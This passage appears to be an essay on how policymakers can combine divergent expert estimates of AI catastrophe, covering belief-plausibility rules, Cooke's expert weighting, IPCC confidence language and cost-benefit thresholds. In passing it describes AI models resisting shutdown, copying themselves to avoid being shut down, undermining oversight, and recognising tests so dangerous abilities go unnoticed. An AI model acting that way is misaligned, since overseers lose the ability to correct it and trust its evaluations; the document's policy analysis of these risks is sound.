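Two experts who both say 25% may mean very different things. One with the numbers (0.25, 0.75, 0) claims to know everything relevant and considers catastrophe fairly implausible, while one with (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) has almost no evidence either way and can hardly rule anything out. Lohn also shows that the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250, could in principle have had the same belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about how strong the evidence for safety was.

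Lohn converts the three numbers to a probability by dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties. This works for the die, where 1/6 divided by 3/6 is 1/3. But if an expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, the formula gives 0.15/0.15, or 100%, even though a little evidence on one side and none on the other doesn't justify certainty.

### Dempster's and Yager's rules

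Lohn then combines the estimates of two independent experts, who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If each expert's remaining weight represents ignorance, neither has any evidence against catastrophe. The pair gives no support for catastrophe only if both are ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. Their combined belief in catastrophe is therefore 0.32, higher than either expert's own, and its plausibility is 1.

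If each expert assigns all the remaining weight to safety, the two partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert points to catastrophe and the other to safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves belief at 0.03 and raises plausibility to 0.32.

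| What the rest means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of safety | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

When nobody admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as multiplying odds and has the same weakness. For Yudkowsky's 95% and LeCun's 0.01%, it discards a conflict of 0.95 and gives a belief of 0.19% with no ignorance, even though the two estimates are so far apart. Yager's rule gives a belief of about 0.01% and a plausibility of 95%. This describes their disagreement much more accurately, but it only repeats the two numbers the listener began with.

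Treating the rest of each expert's probability as ignorance, all five estimates combine to give a 96% belief in catastrophe. Every added expert raises that figure, including LeCun, because his 0.01% counts as a little evidence for catastrophe and none against it.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which extends the geometric mean to all three numbers. One of his reasons is external Bayesianity, which means that pooling before or after learning new evidence gives the same result. But in his footnote he describes a different property, that the order of combining experts doesn't matter, and says that averaging fails this test. Ordinary averaging passes it. With experts at 15%, 20% and 60%, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 38.75%.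 Averaging each of the first two with the third, and then averaging the two results, also gives 38.75%.

Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give very different results, some of them paradoxical, and that no rule is always best. He also concedes that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that they have had less practice estimating belief and plausibility than probability. He says the main aim is to describe and communicate risk better, with accuracy second.

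The computer scientist Judea Pearl has often criticised this approach. Lohn cites him when warning that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability. For example, if the two experts had both relied on the same article, their combined belief of 0.32 would be too high, and a policymaker who read it as a minimum would overestimate the danger. Pearl does agree that belief and plausibility offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

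That language is more useful than the rules for combining it. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. Hinton's answers might show whether he says 15% because he has good reasons to expect people to keep control of AI or because he has very little idea what will happen.

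## Regulators and divided experts: how a decision can use the estimates

Officials who manage the risks from nuclear reactors and volcanoes relied on experts who disagreed long before anyone asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They couldn't wait for a disaster to find out who was right, so some began testing the experts on smaller questions.

### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known test, which he calls the classical model. Experts answer the questions the officials care about, which nobody can check in time, and also test questions from their own field, whose answers only the organisers know or will soon learn. For example, a volcanologist might estimate the height of an ash plume when colleagues have measured it but not yet published the measurement. For each question, the expert gives a best guess and a range they are 90% sure contains the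 answer.

Each expert gets two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for informativeness. Statistical accuracy is, roughly, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by chance. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the answer on seven of ten questions, that probability is about 9 in a million. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, and it is included because anyone can be accurate by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

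Accuracy usually matters far more than informativeness. Suppose one expert scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness, while a more confident colleague scores 0.0005 and 3. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.4 and 0.0015, so the first expert gets 99.6% of the weight.

Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) lists 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and 2015, for clients such as the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency. The volcano observatory on the Caribbean island of Montserrat has run its own long programme. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* discusses how climate scientists have applied the method to the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica.

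### Do the weights beat a simple average?

The weighted combination of experts beat an equal-weight average in 32 of the 33 studies when both were scored on the test questions that set the weights. That is weak evidence, because the weights favour whoever did well on those questions. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted combination scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times.

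The weighted combination improved on the simple average by giving narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, it was about twice as informative but only about 75% as statistically accurate. An official who mainly wants to avoid surprises might therefore prefer the simple average.

Cooke was also testing his own method, and other researchers found less benefit from it. Clemen, whose 1989 review favoured simple averages, found that the weighted combination did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. All three left out one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke consider unfair to the method. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's score, so the expert gets extra weight on that question.

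Testing experts seems to help somewhat, but the evidence against trusting an untested expert is much stronger. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation* (2018), report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Prominence doesn't seem to identify the accurate ones. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them did about as well as weighting them equally. In the few studies where experts rated one another, the highly rated ones tended to do worse on the test.

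### Test questions for AI

A regulator could set a test like this for AI experts. Benchmark scores would be easy to use, but they would mostly test predictions of the speed of AI progress. Better questions would be about control and about how society responds:

- In what percentage of trials will a company's next model disobey an instruction to shut down?
- How many serious incidents will large AI developers report next year, and in how many will an outsider have noticed the problem first?
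- After the next serious incident, how many months will it take a government to impose a new rule?

These questions resemble Carlsmith's premises about difficulty, damage and disempowerment, and different experts might do well on each.

Good scores on short-range questions wouldn't show that someone is right about extinction. An engineer's knowledge of how often valves fail also helps in estimating the risk of a reactor accident, but a superintelligent system might behave quite differently from the models of 2026. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. Testing experts on these questions would be more useful for finding those who are overconfident. If the right answer usually falls outside someone's 90% ranges, an official has a good reason to discount that person's estimate of 95% or 0.01% for extinction.

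### How the UN climate panel reports uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reports likelihood and confidence separately. Its likelihood terms stand for probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66%. Its confidence terms indicate how much to trust a finding. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, explains that confidence depends on the amount of evidence and how much experts agree.

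A report on AI in this style might put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, with low confidence because the evidence is limited and the experts disagree. A minister would then know that the figure could change a lot within a year. The answers to Lohn's two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe, would give the minister similar information.

*Confident, likely, or both* recounts criticism that the climate scientists applied their own system inconsistently in their fifth major report, and that the differences between its scales are unclear. With AI, busy readers may also take "low confidence" to mean that a catastrophe is unlikely, when it only means that nobody knows much about the probability.

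### The case against using the numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think officials should ignore these probabilities, however they are labelled. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. If it stops companies from releasing their models openly because of a forecast, it has to be able to explain the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to explain one and think all three fail.

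A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events. Car insurers do this well, and their estimates might vary by only about 20% depending on which past accidents they use. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

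A forecaster can also rely on a theory. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how people could lose control of AI.

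Finally, a forecaster can cite a good record as a reason to be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to be 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

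That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in which questions they get affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. But nobody has 800 settled questions about rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the practical conclusion still holds.

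### Refusing a number still implies one

An official who rejects a safety measure is acting as if the risk were too low to justify the measure, even if the official never states a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also make implicit probability judgments. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a figure of around 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which compares two probabilities that nobody can check against outcomes.

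Doing nothing can also be the wrong policy. One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody can estimate the risk, we can't be confident that leaving AI companies alone is the safe choice. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That rule is sensible for a ban on open models, but it doesn't help much when a government is dividing its research budget, because that doesn't restrict anyone.

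Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "experts say 10%" is a poor justification for a law. An official has to give the reasons behind the number in a form people can examine. But the official can't decide without some view of whether the risk is large enough to matter.

### How the International AI Safety Report treats disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did Hinton and Russell. Governments asked for this series of reports after a 2023 summit in Britain, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The section on loss of control says that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", with some experts considering such scenarios implausible and others considering extinction plausible. It gives no probability, although Bengio, who chairs the project, has publicly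 given 20% for a catastrophic outcome.

The report then explains what the experts disagree about. For people to lose control, AI systems would need the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. A minister can investigate each of these conditions, which is more useful than knowing that one expert says 20% and another says 0.01%.

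But "some experts" could mean 2% of them or 60%, so a reader can't tell whether a prominent thinker speaks for a fringe or for half the field. Publishing the spread of estimates next to the reasons would solve this without endorsing any one number. The report already uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute elsewhere, so this wouldn't be a big change.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warns in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel, which has 40 members and a mandate to record disagreements as well as consensus, also says there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions.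 But Bengio co-chairs the panel, so its agreement with the earlier report isn't fully independent confirmation.

### When the estimate changes the decision

Officials can often avoid arguing about whom to trust by first working out how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. A measure pays for itself if

probability of catastrophe > cost of the measure / (share of the risk it removes × size of the loss)

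Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. If it costs 20 units, the probability must be above 20%.

The 1-unit measure is worth taking at either Hinton's 10–20% or the expert panel's 2% by 2050, assuming that the different catastrophes they describe would cause the same loss. Giving some weight to Yudkowsky's 95% would strengthen the case but not change the decision. An official would have to give a lot of weight to LeCun or the 2022 superforecasters to reject the measure.

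Yudkowsky's weight can determine whether an official adopts the 20-unit measure. An official who starts from the panel's 2% and gives Yudkowsky a fifth of the weight gets an average of 20.6%, just enough to act. With a weight of one eleventh, the average is 10.5% and the measure fails. The weight needed to reach the threshold also depends on the formula: about 19% with the ordinary mean, but about 37% with the geometric mean of odds.

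The share of the risk that a measure removes matters as much as the probability, and a p(doom) does not measure it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what an intervention would change. If the 1-unit measure removes only a twentieth of the risk, its threshold doubles to 2%, and the panel's figure no longer clearly supports it.

Very worried people may also expect ordinary measures to achieve little. Someone who puts the risk at 95% and thinks a measure would remove a thousandth of it expects a benefit of 0.95 units, less than the 1-unit cost. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and thinks the measure would remove a tenth of it expects 2 units. Combining the first person's probability with the second person's view of the measure would therefore be a mistake.

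### How one high estimate can take over

The highest estimate dominates an ordinary mean, so it can also decide an expected-value calculation. Suppose an official gives the superforecasters' 0.38% a weight of 95% and Yudkowsky's estimate a weight of 5%. The average is 5.1%, so the 1-unit measure passes easily, although it would fail on the superforecasters' figure alone.

The assumed size of the loss can have an even larger effect. If the loss is a million units instead of a thousand, the threshold for the 20-unit measure falls from 20% to 0.02%. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can keep raising the loss until almost any measure passes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

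The comparison is fair when the probability is tiny and the loss is practically infinite. It doesn't apply to a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, which any government would take seriously if it came from a virus. The possible benefits of AI can also be very large. Growiec and Prettner find that a government acting for everyone's welfare should pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI, and might prefer not to build the most powerful systems. The exception is when the benefits of ever greater wealth have no upper limit, in which case they can outweigh the danger.

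An official can guard against this by putting a finite figure on the loss and repeating the calculation without the highest estimate, then without the lowest. If the decision stays the same, the official doesn't need to settle how far to trust the people who gave those estimates. If it changes, the official knows which estimate's supporting argument to examine most closely, and should tell the public that the decision depends on it.

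### Measures that make sense at any estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The table adds such a policy to the two measures above. It costs 1 unit, prevents 2 units of damage from ordinary cyberattacks, and reduces the risk of catastrophe by a twentieth. Each figure in the table is the expected benefit minus the cost.

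| Measure | LeCun (0.01%) | Expert panel (2%) | Hinton (15%) | Yudkowsky (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, removes a tenth of the risk | −1 | +1 | +14 | +94 |
| Costs 20, removes a tenth of the risk | −20 | −18 | −5 | +75 |
| Costs 1, also prevents cyberattacks | +1 | +2 | +8.5 | +48.5 |

LeCun and Yudkowsky could both support some measures even though they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Better security at AI companies might be one, since it protects against ordinary thieves as well as rogue AI. Research on how to test AI systems might be another, because companies also want to know whether their products work.

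But a policy that everyone can accept may be far too weak. At Yudkowsky's estimate, the cyberattack measure would still leave a risk of about 90%. The reader who said uncertainty cuts both ways also suggested that policies should help if the risk turns out to be high. A government that adopted only uncontroversial measures would in effect be relying on the most worried experts being wrong.

It could reduce that bet by passing strict rules that take effect only after a specified warning sign, such as a finding that AI models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Sceptics in the 2023 project gave that finding about a 1% chance. If it triggered a restriction that caused a loss of 20 units, a sceptic would expect an average loss of only about 0.2 units. Worried people, who think the finding is more likely, would get the restriction in the situation they fear.

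Such a rule is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. The law would therefore need to specify what happens if evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### What to ask a prominent witness

When a well-known researcher tells a parliamentary committee that the risk is 25%, the members could learn more by asking:

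- What exactly has a 25% chance of happening, by when, and what are you assuming governments will do?
- What was your figure before you took your colleagues' opinions into account?
- Which part of the problem do you know more about than other experts do, and what have you seen?
- What was your estimate two years ago, and what changed it?
- What do you expect to happen in the next year that people who disagree with you don't expect?
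- How much would the bill in front of us change your figure?

The committee should write down each witness's predictions for the next year and check them before inviting that witness back. After a few hearings it would have a small track record for each witness, based on predictions chosen in advance rather than on memorable successes and failures. It should put the same questions to someone who thinks the danger is negligible, because sceptics can otherwise avoid scrutiny by never giving a number.

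Asking witnesses about the bill may show that they agree on its value even when they disagree about the overall risk. Suppose one witness says that the bill would cut the risk from 25% to 24%, and another says that it would cut it from 2% to 1%. Their estimates of the current risk differ by a factor of more than twelve, but both expect a reduction of one percentage point. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, that reduction is worth 10 units.
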